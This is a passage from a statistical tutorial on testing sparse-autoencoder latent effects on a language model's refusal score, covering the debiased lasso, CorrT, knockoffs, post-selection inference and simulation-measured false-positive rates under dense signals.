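whatever the value of k. The reason is that a real effect of latent j can look almost identical to omitted-variable bias. Compare two models in which all the latents have variance 1:

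- In model A, latent j has a coefficient of h, and no other latent is linked to it or affects refusal.
- In model B, latent j has a coefficient of zero. Each of m other latents has a coefficient of √(h/m) in the regression for refusal and the same coefficient in the regression for latent j.

The omitted latents in model B contribute m × h/m = h to the covariance between latent j and refusal, exactly as much as the real effect contributes in model A. With suitable noise variances, the variances of z and y also match. The only evidence left for model B is the omitted latents' m small correlations with latent j and m with refusal. If h is a small multiple of s log p / n and m is about s/2, these correlations are of order √(log p / n), the size of the largest chance correlations among p unrelated features. The researcher also doesn't know which m latents to examine.

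Bradic and colleagues construct versions of model B around every alternative within this distance of the null, then average over all choices of the m latents. In large samples, no test can distinguish the average from the alternative. They call this *uniform non-testability*, meaning that every test whose size is at most α across the whole null set has power of at most α against every alternative in the group, which is no better than rejecting at random with probability α.

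This is stronger than the usual worst-case result, which shows only that each test fails against at least one difficult alternative. It also rules out a test that has good power against most effects of this size and fails only in contrived cases. A test that has power against these small effects, and so often rejects in model A, must produce too many false positives in some version of model B, where the null is true.

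The result also rules out adapting to s. When s may be well above √n / log p, an interval that is valid for all such values cannot become shorter, in order of magnitude, just because latent j has few links. Bradic and colleagues construct a test that reaches the detection limit, but it splits the data into four parts and requires s and several bounds on the model as inputs, so they describe it as of purely theoretical interest.

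In the a = b = 0.3 example, s is 2,001, far above n / log p ≈ 130. At that density, the theory does not guarantee detection of even an effect that stays the same size as n grows. The situation improves if the researcher can assume that the signal is sparse. *De-Biasing The Lasso With Degrees-of-Freedom Adjustment* (Bellec and Zhang, 2019) restates a lower bound in which the smaller of k and s determines the extra error, so only one of the two regressions, for refusal or for latent j, needs to be sparse.

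### CorrT and neighbourhood regression

CorrT does not require the researcher to know which of the two regressions is sparse. To test β = 0, Zhu and Bradic regress y on X and z on X, keep the two residual vectors ε̂ and û, and compute

T = Σ ε̂ᵢûᵢ / √(Σ ε̂ᵢ²ûᵢ²)

The cut-off is again 1.96. If latent j's regression is sparse, û is close to the true residual u. Even if a very poor estimate of γ leaves most of the dense signal in ε̂, u is unrelated to anything in ε̂ when β is zero, so the products of û and ε̂ average zero. If the signal is sparse, the same argument applies with the roles reversed. The variance of the numerator differs between the two cases, and the denominator adjusts to whichever holds.

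Zhu and Bradic choose the coefficients with the smallest sum of absolute values that satisfy three constraints, because an ordinary lasso does not give residuals with the properties this argument requires. No feature may have a large average product with the residuals, no single residual may dominate the rest, and the residuals must retain at least a small part of the original outcome. The last two constraints keep the statistic stable when the coefficients are too dense to estimate. A data-driven rule sets the tolerance in the first constraint, and the method allows the noise variance to differ between observations.

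When p exceeds n, CorrT's guarantee requires the sparse regression to have far fewer than √n / (log p)^(5/2) non-zero coefficients. It also requires the sum of the other regression's squared coefficients to be bounded. With 1,000 prompts and 2,000 latents, the limit on non-zero coefficients is about 0.2, which would rule out even one if it were an exact cut-off.

In sparse models, CorrT has the same large-sample power as the debiased lasso. It can also detect effects of order 1/√n when the signal is dense and every latent has only a small covariance with the combined signal, or when the signal combines a dense part like this with a few strong coefficients. The test treats the dense part as noise, which lowers its power. Suppose latent j has a true coefficient of 0.1, its unexplained part u has variance 1, and n is 1,000. By Zhu and Bradic's formula, a 5% test has 89% power if the signal is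 sparse and the noise variance is 1, but 61% if weak latents add another unit of variance.

The limits that Bradic and colleagues prove also apply to CorrT. If both regressions are dense and both estimates are zero, ε̂ and û equal y and z. The statistic then measures the overall correlation between y and z, which includes the omitted-variable bias.

*Principled Inference in Dense High-Dimensional Linear Models via Local Conditional Sparsity* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler procedure for dense signals. It runs a lasso of the tested feature on all the others, takes the selected features as the tested feature's estimated neighbourhood, and regresses the outcome on the tested feature and that neighbourhood alone. Unlike double selection, it does not run a lasso for the outcome, which here is refusal. If the neighbourhood is complete, the omitted features are uncorrelated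 with the part of the tested feature that the neighbourhood does not predict, so leaving them out adds noise but no bias.

The estimate can be biased when the lasso misses a link between latents. Suppose latent k has a coefficient of 0.5 for refusal and predicts latent j with a coefficient of 0.05. A lasso of latent j on the others would probably miss such a weak link, which would shift the estimate of latent j's coefficient by about 0.025, most of a standard error with 1,000 prompts. Double selection would avoid this bias because its lasso for refusal would easily select latent k. Skipping that lasso makes sense when all the coefficients are weak, but it is risky when some are strong and others are weak.

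### Adjusting the debiased lasso for the features it selects

When the lasso selects many latents, its residuals shrink and the correction built from them becomes too small. The debiased estimate therefore needs a degrees-of-freedom adjustment, which divides the correction by 1 − k̂/n, where k̂ is the number of selected latents. Without this adjustment, an estimate with 200 selected latents and 1,000 prompts would retain a fifth of the lasso's bias.

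Bellec and Zhang show that, for the least favourable combinations of coefficients, the lasso's initial bias is of order √(k log p / n), and the unadjusted estimate retains about k/n of it. This remainder is small compared with 1/√n only if k is well below n^(2/3) (100 when n = 1,000), up to logarithmic factors. With the adjustment, the estimate is efficient for every combination of coefficients if the researcher knows the covariance and k log(p/k) is small relative to n. The adjustment makes little difference when the lasso's initial bias is small, which is why some earlier studies did not find a need for it.

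That condition still requires k to be a vanishing fraction of n. Celentano and colleagues allow k to grow in proportion to n when the features are normally distributed with known covariance. Their work follows a result for independent features in *Hypothesis Testing in High-Dimensional Regression under the Gaussian Random Design Model* (Javanmard and Montanari, 2014). When p and n are of similar size, their approximate sparsity condition covers any coefficient vector whose squares have a bounded sum, which includes the dense examples.

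Both results guarantee coverage only on average, so a researcher who computes 95% intervals for 2,000 latents cannot tell which ones will miss the true value. The intervals for 20 particular latents could all miss, because this would add only one percentage point to the average miss rate. That would be a serious problem if the researcher cared about those 20, for instance because they have the most links to other latents. Celentano and colleagues explain that their bounds describe the whole vector of estimates and are too coarse to track the error in one coordinate.

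A leave-one-out method closes this gap. The researcher fits the lasso for y without latent j, then measures the association between the residuals and u, the unpredicted part of latent j. This gives an interval with approximately correct coverage for each individual coefficient, and a test of β = 0 with exactly the right false positive rate at any sample size. Both the interval and the test still require the researcher to know the features' covariance.

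In 1,000 simulated datasets with 25 observations, 100 correlated features and 20 strong coefficients, the leave-one-out and adjusted intervals behaved almost identically. When the true coefficient was zero, the 5% tests based on them rejected 5.0% and 4.6% of the time, compared with 6.3% without the adjustment. For a non-zero coefficient, the unadjusted intervals covered the true value only 78% of the time, compared with 94% for the adjusted ones. The adjustment is thus more important for estimating effect sizes than for avoiding false positives. It also has little effect when all the coefficients are weak. In the refusal example, the lasso selects about 25 latents, so the correction changes by less than 3%.

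### Ordinary regression when there are more prompts than features

If the researcher can score more prompts than there are latents, ordinary least squares needs no sparsity in either regression. It uses the residual from regressing z on X, which is exactly uncorrelated with every column of X in the sample, so the other latents' contributions drop out of the estimate whatever their coefficients. If the noise is normal with constant variance, the usual t-test has exactly the right size for any p below n.

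The noise in a refusal score probably varies between prompts, since some requests are borderline and others are not. The usual robust standard error handles this by using each prompt's squared residual as an estimate of its noise variance. With many regressors, those squared residuals are too small, because the regression has fitted part of the noise. If M is the matrix that turns y into residuals, the expected squared residual for prompt i is

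E(êᵢ²) = Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ² σⱼ²

where σⱼ² is the noise variance for prompt j. When the variance is constant, this averages (1 − p/n)σ². With p equal to half of n, the robust standard error is about 29% too small, and a 5% test has a size of about 17%.

Standard errors designed for many controls can correct this by treating the equations as a linear system and solving for the variances. The system has a unique solution if every prompt's leverage is below one half, where leverage measures how strongly a prompt's own outcome determines its fitted value. Average leverage is p/n, so this condition requires more than twice as many prompts as latents. With SAE latents, the condition can fail even in large samples. If a latent is active on only one prompt, the regression can fit that prompt perfectly, so the prompt's leverage is 1 and its residual contains no information about the noise. The researcher would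 have to drop such latents or combine them.

The table compares ordinary regression with the known-precision estimate for 2,000 latents in total. It assumes that the features are normally distributed and that the noise, the dense signal and the unpredicted part of the tested latent each have variance 1.

| Scored prompts | Standard error, ordinary regression | Standard error, known precision matrix | Size of a 5% test with uncorrected robust errors |
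|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.045 | 0.028 | 38% |
| 4,000 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 0.011 | 0.014 | 8% |
| 20,000 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 6% |

Ordinary regression effectively loses one observation per latent, but it removes the dense signal from the noise. A method that uses a known precision matrix keeps those observations, but the dense signal remains in its noise. In this example, the two methods perform equally well at 4,000 prompts, and ordinary regression is better with more. If the dense signal were weaker, ordinary regression would need more prompts to match the other method.

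### Randomisation tests and knockoffs

A conditional randomisation test gets its validity from the distribution of the features and makes no assumption about how they affect the outcome. Celentano and colleagues describe the method, which tests whether latent j and refusal are independent once the other latents are held fixed. In a correctly specified linear model, this is the same as the full-model null. The steps are:

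1. For each prompt, draw a synthetic value of latent j from its distribution given the other latents, without looking at the refusal score.
2. Compute any measure of importance for the real latent, such as the strength of its association with the lasso's residuals.
3. Compute the same measure with the synthetic values in place of the real ones, and repeat this with, say, 999 independent draws.
4. Reject at the 5% level if the real latent's measure is among the 50 largest of the 1,000.

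If the null is true, the real latent is one more draw from the same distribution, so it is equally likely to occupy any rank. The test therefore has a false-positive rate of 5% for any sample size and any number of weak latents. Measuring importance with a badly fitting model lowers the test's power but does not raise this rate. Celentano and colleagues' leave-one-out test is a conditional randomisation test in which a formula replaces the simulated draws.

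The draws must come from latent j's conditional distribution given the other latents. Shuffling latent j's values across prompts breaks its links to the other latents, so it tests whether latent j and refusal are associated at all. In the a = b = 0.3 example, a shuffling test would reject the true full-model null about 75% of the time, as double selection did. Unscored prompts can help a researcher learn the conditional distribution, but this is harder than estimating θ because the test requires the entire distribution of a latent that is usually zero and occasionally large.

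Knockoffs apply the same principle to all the features at once. The researcher constructs a synthetic copy of every latent without using the outcomes, so that exchanging any set of latents with their copies leaves the joint distribution of all the features unchanged. A model then gives every latent and every copy an importance score. The difference between a latent's score and its copy's score, W, is equally likely to be positive or negative if the latent is null. The number of latents with W below −t therefore estimates how many null latents have W above t. The method selects every latent above the smallest t at which

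(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t)

is no more than the target, such as 10%. This controls the false discovery rate at the target level, again for any signal. If all 2,000 latents have non-zero coefficients, the guarantee is true but empty, since no selection can be a false discovery under the full-model null.

Weak signals still reduce power because neither method makes an individual effect easier to detect. In the refusal example with 400 relevant latents and independent features, the unexplained contributions of the other latents raise the standard error from 0.032 to about 0.045. A conditional randomisation test at the 5% level then has about 20% power to detect each relevant latent, compared with 35% if the other latents contributed nothing.

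Knockoffs do worse here because they must separate the 400 latents that matter from 1,600 null ones. If the importance score is the absolute average product with refusal, then at the most favourable threshold about 16 latents have W above t and between five and six have W below −t, so the estimated false discovery rate is about 40%. With a target of 10%, the method would usually select nothing.

### Testing many features jointly

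Some recent work avoids the difficulty by testing many coefficients together. *Adaptive Test Procedure for High Dimensional Regression Coefficient* (2026) tests whether a large set of features adds any explanatory power to a small baseline model. Tests that sum evidence across all the features tend to work well when the signal is dense, while those that use the largest single association tend to work well when it is sparse. Because researchers rarely know how sparse the signal is, the paper combines statistics suited to different degrees of sparsity. *Rank-based Maxsum test for high dimensional regression coefficient* (2026) also combines the two kinds of evidence, using ranks to limit the influence of extreme values. In simulations with 1,000 datasets per setting, its false-positive rate stayed reasonably close to 5%, even with heavy-tailed or contaminated noise.

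Many weak associations can add up to strong evidence. In the example with 400 relevant latents, the sum of squared associations is nearly eight standard deviations above its expected value under the joint null. The largest single association would often look unremarkable, because each relevant latent's expected association is only about 1.1 standard errors from zero. A researcher could therefore be almost certain that the latents collectively matter to refusal but have only a one-in-five chance of detecting any particular relevant latent.

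## Tests run after the lasso has chosen the features

The tests described so far are for a latent that the researcher picked in advance. Many researchers instead run the lasso on all 2,000 latents, keep those with non-zero coefficients, and test only those. Because the lasso has already used the refusal scores to pick these latents, ordinary p-values computed from the same scores are too small. The null hypothesis usually also changes from the full-model null to the submodel null.

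### Why selection makes p-values too small

In *A significance test for the lasso* (2013), Lockhart, Taylor and colleagues simulated 100 observations of ten uncorrelated predictors, none related to the outcome. They picked the predictor that reduced the squared error most and tested it with the usual 5% cut-off. The test rejected the null hypothesis about 39% of the time. This is close to the 40% probability (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one of ten null predictors is significant. A published comment on the paper, *Discussion* (2014), explains that the test statistic should be compared with the largest of ten chi-squared draws instead of a single one. With 2,000 unrelated latents, at least one is practically certain to be significant, and the selected latent's p-value is typically about 0.0003.

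The lasso applies a threshold instead of picking one winner. In *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2014) use a simple version of this to define the relevant error rate. Scientists measure many quantities, each with a standard error of 1, and test only those whose estimates exceed 1 in absolute value. A 5% test then rejects 16% of the true nulls tested. They call this the selective type I error, the probability of rejecting a true null given that the researcher chose to test it. Raising the cut-off from 1.96 to 2.41 brings this error rate back to 5%.

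Suppose that none of the 2,000 latents matters and that the noise has variance 1. With 1,000 prompts, the standard lasso penalty is 0.123 and the standard error is 0.032, so the lasso selects a latent only if its estimate is at least 3.9 standard errors from zero. An ordinary 5% test has a cut-off of only 1.96, so it will reject the null hypothesis for every selected latent. Even the Bonferroni cut-off of 4.21 is too low, since about 26% of the selected latents would pass it. (These figures, and similar ones below, are approximate because they ignore chance correlations between latents.) Liu, Markovic and Tibshirani (2018), in *More powerful post-selection inference, with application to the Lasso*, found the same problem in simulations with 100 observations, 250 features and no signal. Their nominal 90% Bonferroni intervals contained the true value only 47% of the time.

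### The exact conditional test

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2013), in *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso*, correct for selection by working out which refusal scores would have led the lasso to the same choice. Let M be the set of selected latents and s the signs of their coefficients. The lasso returns M and s exactly when two conditions hold:

- The selected latents' coefficients, (X_MᵀX_M)⁻¹(X_Mᵀy − nλs), have the signs in s.
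- Each unselected latent's average product with the residuals is smaller than λ in absolute value.

Once M and s are fixed, both conditions are linear in y and together take the form Ay ≤ b, where A and b depend on the activations and the penalty but not on the scores. The lasso therefore divides the space of possible score vectors into flat-sided regions, one for each combination of latents and signs.

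The test statistic is the ordinary least-squares estimate for latent j in a regression on only the latents in M. It is a weighted sum of the scores, t = ηᵀy. If the noise is normal with constant variance, the rest of the information in y is independent of t. With the rest held fixed, each inequality in Ay ≤ b becomes an upper or lower limit on t. The tightest limits, V⁻ and V⁺, bound the values of t that leave the lasso's selection unchanged. After selection, t therefore follows its original normal distribution truncated to the interval from V⁻ to V⁺.

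If the submodel coefficient is zero and t has standard error SE, the quantity

F = [Φ(t/SE) − Φ(V⁻/SE)] / [Φ(V⁺/SE) − Φ(V⁻/SE)]

is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. When the lasso gives latent j a positive sign and the researcher tests for a positive effect, the p-value is 1 − F. Its distribution is exact at any sample size.

With uncorrelated latents, V⁻ equals the penalty, 0.123, and V⁺ is infinite. An estimate of 0.13 has an ordinary p-value of 0.00004. Its conditional p-value is 0.41, because 41% of the null estimates large enough for selection are at least that large. The estimate has to exceed 0.145 to be significant at the 5% level in the conditional test.

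Conditional intervals can be very wide when an estimate lies close to a limit, because many coefficients could have produced it. Lee and colleagues find that strong effects keep almost the same intervals as in ordinary regression, while variables that barely entered the model get wide ones. When the signal is dense, nearly every selected latent barely enters the model and so gets a wide interval. For example, a latent with a true coefficient of 0.05 passes a threshold of 0.123 only when chance pushes its estimate up, and it usually passes by a small margin.

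Conditioning on the signs also reduces precision somewhat. A researcher could condition on M alone, but would then have to combine the intervals for up to 2^|M| sign patterns, or about 34 million if the lasso selects 25 latents.

Liu and colleagues attribute most of the lost precision to a different source, conditioning on the whole selected set M. The test has to do this when M defines the coefficient, and small changes in the data would often add or drop some other feature. They therefore let only the strongest selected features define the submodel. On HIV data with 1,057 samples and 210 mutation sites, the lasso selected 36 mutations, and their intervals were roughly half as long as those that condition on the full set. This helps when a few features clearly stand out, which they don't if refusal depends on 400 latents of equal strength.

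### Sample splitting and data carving

A simpler remedy is to run the lasso on 500 of the prompts and test the selected latents by ordinary regression on the other 500. Ordinary p-values are valid on the second half because it was not used to select the latents. The noise can have any reasonable distribution, and the researcher can estimate its variance from the second half's residuals.

Splitting the sample makes the intervals wider by a factor of about √2. In Lee and colleagues' analysis of a diabetes dataset, where the lasso selected four variables, the conditional intervals nearly matched the ordinary ones for the strong effects, while the split-sample intervals were wider by this factor. One variable that was significant under ordinary regression was not significant under either method.

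The lasso also has less data for finding the right latents. In the refusal example with 400 latents of strength 0.05, halving the sample raises the penalty from 0.123 to 0.174. The lasso then selects about eight of the 400, down from 17, along with about seven null latents. The test on the second half has about 12% power for each of the eight, so the researcher can expect to confirm one.

Fithian and colleagues propose *data carving* as a compromise. The lasso uses only part of the data, but the test uses all of it and conditions on the selection. The information in the first part that the lasso did not use up is then still available for the test. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) describes the resulting test as rejecting strictly more often than a split-sample test while keeping the same control of selective error. Fithian and colleagues compared the methods in simulations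 with 100 observations, 200 correlated features and seven strong effects:

| Method | Lasso found all seven | Power when it did |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional test, lasso on all 100 | 99% | 80% |
| Splitting, lasso on 75 | 68% | 47% |
| Carving, lasso on 75 | 68% | 97% |
| Splitting, lasso on 50 | 9% | 93% |
| Carving, lasso on 50 | 9% | 99% |

The false-positive rates were all 5% or 6%. However, the carving test in this comparison assumes that the selected features account for the entire mean of the outcome, which can be true when there are seven strong effects but practically never is when there are hundreds of weak ones.

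A two-variable example from Fithian and colleagues shows why the assumption matters. A researcher takes two measurements, each with a standard error of 1, and tests whether the one that is larger in absolute value has a true mean of zero. The measurements are 2.9 and 2.5. If the researcher assumes that the second has a true mean of zero, the p-value for the first is 0.007. Without that assumption, the researcher must hold the second measurement fixed at 2.5, and the p-value is 0.30. The assumption gives the test more power, but it can produce extra false positives if it is wrong. If the second mean is 2.5 and the first is zero, the more powerful 5% test wrongly rejects in about 18% of the cases in which the researcher tests the first. *Multicarving for high-dimensional post-selection inference* (2020) describes the same trade-off between power and assumptions.

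The exact test of Lee and colleagues avoids this problem. Fithian and colleagues note that the two versions of the test coincide when the lasso uses all the data and the noise variance is known.

### A correct rejection of the wrong null

The conditional test and sample splitting both test coefficients in the submodel of selected features. Lee and colleagues point out that these generally differ from the full-model coefficients unless the selected set contains every feature that matters, which practically never happens with a dense signal.

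In the earlier example with a = b = 0.3, latent j has a full-model coefficient of zero but a submodel coefficient of about 0.083, because it is a proxy for the many weak latents that the lasso leaves out. A researcher who predicts refusal from the selected latents alone should use the submodel coefficient for latent j.

The lasso also favours stand-ins, because a latent that summarises many weak influences predicts well when the lasso can't detect those influences one by one. With 1,000 prompts and a penalty of 0.123, it selects latent j in about 17% of datasets, compared with about 0.02% for a latent unrelated to refusal and to all the other latents.

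After the lasso has selected latent j, the conditional 5% test rejects about 28% of the time. If the researcher splits the prompts, the lasso selects latent j less often, in about 4% of datasets, but the test on the second half then rejects about 46% of the time. These rejection rates measure power against the submodel null but are false-positive rates under the full-model null, so splitting, which has more power here, also produces more false positives about the full model per latent tested. With 10,000 prompts, the lasso selects latent j practically every time, and both tests reject practically every time.

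The same issue arises with other kinds of outcome. If the researcher records only whether the model refused, logistic regression is the natural choice. *Post-selection inference in generalized linear models via parametric programming* (2026) defines the target in that setting as the submodel's closest approximation to the true model, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. For survival times, *Statistical inference after variable selection in Cox models* (2026) makes the same distinction between targets, with splitting and exact conditional tests targeting the submodel and the debiased lasso targeting the full model.

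For researchers who want the full-model coefficient, Liu and colleagues construct a test that uses the lasso only to decide which coefficients to report and keeps all the features in the regression. The test conditions only on latent j's own selection, so its intervals are shorter. However, the full-model coefficient is well defined only with more observations than features. When features outnumber observations, the required matrix inverse doesn't exist, and they suggest replacing it with an approximation like the one in the debiased lasso, which is unreliable when the signal is dense.

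### Which noise variance to use

Lee and colleagues allow each prompt to have its own expected score, and these expected scores need not follow a linear or sparse model. A dense mean, one that depends on many features, therefore does not invalidate the test. But the test requires a known noise variance, and with a dense mean the researcher has to decide what counts as noise.

The exact test treats the 1,000 prompts as fixed, so its coefficient describes only those prompts. Suppose the latents are independent, many weak ones together contribute a variance of 1, and latent j has no connection to refusal. Latent j's submodel coefficient is then zero in the population of prompts, but in any particular 1,000 prompts, small chance correlations with the omitted latents give it a fixed-prompt coefficient that is typically about 0.03 in magnitude. The researcher could find that coefficient again by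 collecting new replies to the same prompts, but it would disappear on new prompts.

The test is exact for the fixed-prompt coefficient if the researcher uses only the variance between replies to the same prompt, which is 1 here. Using the residual variance, which is about 2 because the lasso has explained so little, gives the test the correct size for the population coefficient. The table gives the approximate rejection rate of a 5% conditional test once the lasso has selected latent j.

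| Noise variance in the test | Population coefficient is zero | Fixed-prompt coefficient is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1, from repeated replies | 21% | 5% |
| 2, from residuals | 5% | 0.3% |

Most researchers want to generalise to new prompts, so the larger variance is usually the better choice, but it leaves little power. For a latent with a coefficient of 0.05, the conditional test with variance 2 rejects about 12% of the time after selection, no more often than the split-sample test. However, the conditional test starts from about 17 relevant latents instead of eight, so on average it confirms two instead of one.

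Lee and colleagues note that overestimating the noise makes the intervals conservative if the test statistic satisfies a monotonicity condition. The noise is hard to estimate well when features outnumber observations. Reid, Tibshirani and Friedman (2013), in *A Study of Error Variance Estimation in Lasso Regression*, found that most available estimators had large biases when signals became less sparse and their individual effects stronger. An estimate from the residuals of a cross-validated lasso performed well over a broad range of settings.

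In ordinary regression, a t-test would account for the uncertainty in the variance estimate, but Fithian and colleagues show that this is impossible here without restricting the mean. To remove the unknown variance, the test has to hold fixed both the size of y and everything independent of t. Only two score vectors are then possible, one with the observed t and one with its sign reversed, and they are equally likely under the null. A researcher can avoid this by assuming that the selected latents explain the whole mean, which a dense signal contradicts, or by estimating the variance from other data, such as repeated replies. *Selective inference with unknown variance via the square-root LASSO* (Tian, Loftus and Taylor, 2015) uses a version of the lasso whose penalty does not depend on the noise level, and estimates a separate variance for each selected model.

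Non-normal noise is also a bigger problem here than in an ordinary test. A conditional p-value is a ratio of two small tail probabilities, and in the refusal example both tails lie beyond 3.9 standard errors. A normal approximation that is accurate near 1.96 can be poor that far out. Fithian and colleagues warn that if the selection threshold rises with the sample size, the approximation may never become accurate, even in very large samples. Sample splitting relies on the normal approximation only at the usual cut-off, which is a reason to prefer it for scores that are skewed or limited to a narrow range.

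### Null features enter early even when the effects are strong

All the examples so far have involved weak effects, but Su, Bogdan and Candès (2015) prove in *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path* that even with strong effects, the lasso can't separate real features from null ones when a fixed fraction of the features matters. They study independent, normally distributed features, so a feature with a zero coefficient has no relation to the outcome, and the full-model and population submodel nulls agree.

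The *lasso path* is the sequence of solutions as the penalty falls toward zero from a value high enough that no feature is selected. Su and colleagues' main simulation used 1,010 observations and 1,000 features, of which 200 had a coefficient of 4. The noise had variance 1, so the signal was thousands of times as strong as the noise. Over 100 simulated datasets, the lasso had selected an average of only 32 of the 200 real features when the first null feature entered. By the time it had selected all 200, an average of 15% of the selected features were null. By contrast, ranking the features by the size of their ordinary least-squares estimates put all 200 real ones at the top with probability practically equal to one.

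The false discoveries come from shrinkage. When the penalty is high enough that the lasso has found only half of the real features, it is close to 4 itself. A real feature that has just entered has an estimate near zero, so most of its effect is still in the residuals, as is the effect of every real feature that has not yet entered. For a null feature, these leftovers act as additional noise. If each of the 200 real features left its full effect of 4 in the residuals, the null feature's average product with them would have a standard deviation of

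4 × √(200/1,010) ≈ 1.8

or 0.44 times the penalty. Allowing for the part of the effects that the lasso has already recovered lowers the ratio to about 0.39. A null feature enters when its product exceeds the penalty, which requires a draw about 2.6 standard deviations from zero. About 1% of null features will manage that, or eight of the 800. In one run that Su and colleagues describe in detail, nine had entered by that point, and 8% of the selected features were null.

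Stronger effects don't help because the shrinkage grows with them. If the coefficients were 400 instead of 4, the lasso would select half of them at a penalty near 400, and the leftover signal would be 100 times as large. The ratio of leftover signal to penalty depends on the number of real features relative to the number of observations. With seven real features instead of 200, the ratio would be at most 0.08, and a null feature would need a draw 12 standard deviations from zero to be selected.

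Su and colleagues turn this into a limit on the whole path. Let ε be the fraction of features that matter and u the share of those that the lasso has found. In large samples, the share of selected features that are null is at least

q(u) = 2(1 − ε)Φ(−t) / [2(1 − ε)Φ(−t) + εu]

where t solves a second equation that involves u, ε and the ratio of observations to features. The numerator is the fraction of all features that are null but get selected, and εu is the fraction that are real and get selected. The limit applies at every penalty, including one chosen by cross-validation, and it is the same with and without noise in the outcome.

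For the simulation's dimensions, the formula gives a minimum of 2% when the lasso has found half of the real features and 15% when it has found them all. The minimum applies to the most favourable mixture of very strong and very weak effects, which is why the run with 200 equal effects had 8% at the halfway point instead of 2%. With 1,000 prompts and 2,000 latents, 400 of them relevant, the minimum at the halfway point is 25%. Sometimes the lasso cannot find all the real features at any penalty. With 0.3 observations per feature and 15% of the features relevant, it never finds more than about 68% of the relevant ones, however strong their effects are.

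The theory assumes that the number of real features grows in proportion to the total, but the problem also appears in fairly sparse simulations. These had 250 observations, 1,000 features and 18 real effects, each about nine times the noise's standard deviation. By the time the lasso had found all 18, an average of 13% of the features it had selected were null.

Refitting the selected latents by least squares on held-out prompts removes the lasso's shrinkage. If the latents are independent, a valid 5% test on those prompts will then reject for only about 5% of the null latents that the lasso selected. The regression still omits the relevant latents that the lasso did not select, so if the latents are correlated, the significant ones can again include null latents that are proxies for those omitted.

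## False-positive rates measured in simulations

Most of the false-positive rates given so far for dense signals come from large-sample formulas. Zhu and Bradic measured such rates by simulating data in which the null hypothesis being tested was true and counting how often each test rejected it. Every dataset had 200 observations of 500 features, and every test had a nominal size of 5%. The number of non-zero coefficients, s, ranged from 1 to 500.

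The tested coefficient was 2/√n, or 0.14, and the null hypothesis was that it had this value, so every rejection was a false positive. Two other coefficients were also 0.14, and the remaining non-zero ones were drawn at random between 0 and 0.28. With a noise variance of 1, each coefficient's standard error is about 0.07. A typical coefficient is therefore about two standard errors from zero, so it is roughly as hard to detect as the coefficients of 0.05 in the refusal example.

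Zhu and Bradic compared CorrT with two methods designed for sparse models, the debiased lasso and a score test. The table gives rejection rates for normally distributed features and noise. In the correlated design, adjacent features have a correlation of −0.5, and the correlation weakens with distance. The "predicted" columns give the debiased test's false-positive rate if the lasso selects nothing, calculated from the earlier formula for understated noise.

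| s | Debiased, independent | Predicted | CorrT, independent | Debiased, correlated | Predicted | CorrT, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 6% | 5% | 3% | 5% | 6% |
| 50 | 13% | 20% | 4% | 16% | 13% | 8% |
| 100 | 27% | 30% | 5% | 19% | 20% | 2% |
| 200 | 36% | 43% | 3% | 34% | 30% | 16% |
| 500 | 57% | 60% | 5% | 42% | 48% | 7% |

The score test did about as badly as the debiased test, with rates of 56% and 47% at s = 500.

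Each rate comes from only 100 datasets. If a test's true rate is 5%, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, so the measured rate will usually fall between 1% and 9%. For a true rate near 50%, the standard error is 5 points. The rise in the debiased test's rate is far too large to be due to chance.

CorrT's 16% is also hard to put down to chance, since a valid 5% test would reject 16 or more times out of 100 less than once in 10,000 tries. CorrT reached 16% twice in the correlated design, at s = 200 and s = 3. Its average over the nine values of s in that design was 8.6%, compared with 5.4% over the five other designs that Zhu and Bradic tried. It therefore seems to reject somewhat too often when features are correlated and the sample is this small, but the excess does not grow with s. (By Zhu and Bradic's description, the settings labelled s = 1 and s = 3 both have four non-zero coefficients,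 so CorrT's 6% and 16% there are two estimates of the same rate.)

### Where the excess rejections come from

Zhu and Bradic gave the debiased and score tests the true noise variance and the true precision matrix to avoid arbitrary tuning choices, and argued that the tests should not be expected to do better without this information. Their argument is reasonable for the precision matrix, but knowing the true noise variance makes the debiased test worse when the signal is dense. At s = 500 in the independent design, the other features add about 13.3 to the variance of the outcome, but the standard error includes only the noise variance of 1.

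All ten rates for the debiased test in the table are within two standard errors of the prediction, so understated noise is enough to explain them. Understated noise also explains why the rates at s = 200 and s = 500 are lower in the correlated design. All the coefficients are positive and adjacent features are negatively correlated, so their contributions partly cancel. As a result, the undetected signal at s = 500 has a variance of only about 6.6.

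Using the noise estimate from Zhu and Bradic's scaled lasso would probably have brought the debiased test's false-positive rate close to 5% in the densest settings. The true precision matrix, however, protects the test from omitted-variable bias. The 57% is therefore a poor guide to the false-positive rate of a debiased lasso as researchers normally run it. That rate could be much lower with independent features or even higher with correlated ones.

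In these simulations, each additional non-zero coefficient makes the signal stronger as well as denser. In the independent design, the features explain 8% of the outcome's variance at s = 1, 57% at s = 50 and 93% at s = 500. A behaviour that depends on 500 latents but is mostly noise would inflate the false-positive rate much less.

In sparse simulations, the debiased lasso performs as theory predicts. *Debiased Estimators in High-Dimensional Regression* repeated part of Javanmard and Montanari's original study and found reliable coverage and type I error control.

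### Five weak controls can be enough

Wüthrich and Zhu studied omitted-variable bias in double selection. Their basic simulation has 500 observations and 200 controls, of which only five matter. Each of the five has a coefficient of 1 in the equations for both the outcome and the tested variable. The tested variable's true coefficient in the outcome equation is zero. They then vary the controls' standard deviation. Whether a lasso selects a control depends on the control's strength, meaning its coefficient multiplied by its standard deviation.

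At a strength of 0.05, the lassos almost never select any of the five, but omitting them does little harm. If double selection regresses the outcome on the tested variable alone, the slope is about 0.012, or 0.3 standard errors, and a 5% test has a size of about 6%. At a strength of 0.15, the lassos still almost never select any of the five, and the slope becomes

5 × 0.15² / (1 + 5 × 0.15²) ≈ 0.10

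The average estimate is 2.3 standard errors from zero, so a 5% test would reject the true null about 62% of the time. At 0.3, the lassos select some of the controls in some datasets, which leaves the estimate biased and more variable. At 0.5, they almost always select all five, and the bias disappears. The most harmful controls are therefore those just too weak for the lassos to detect.

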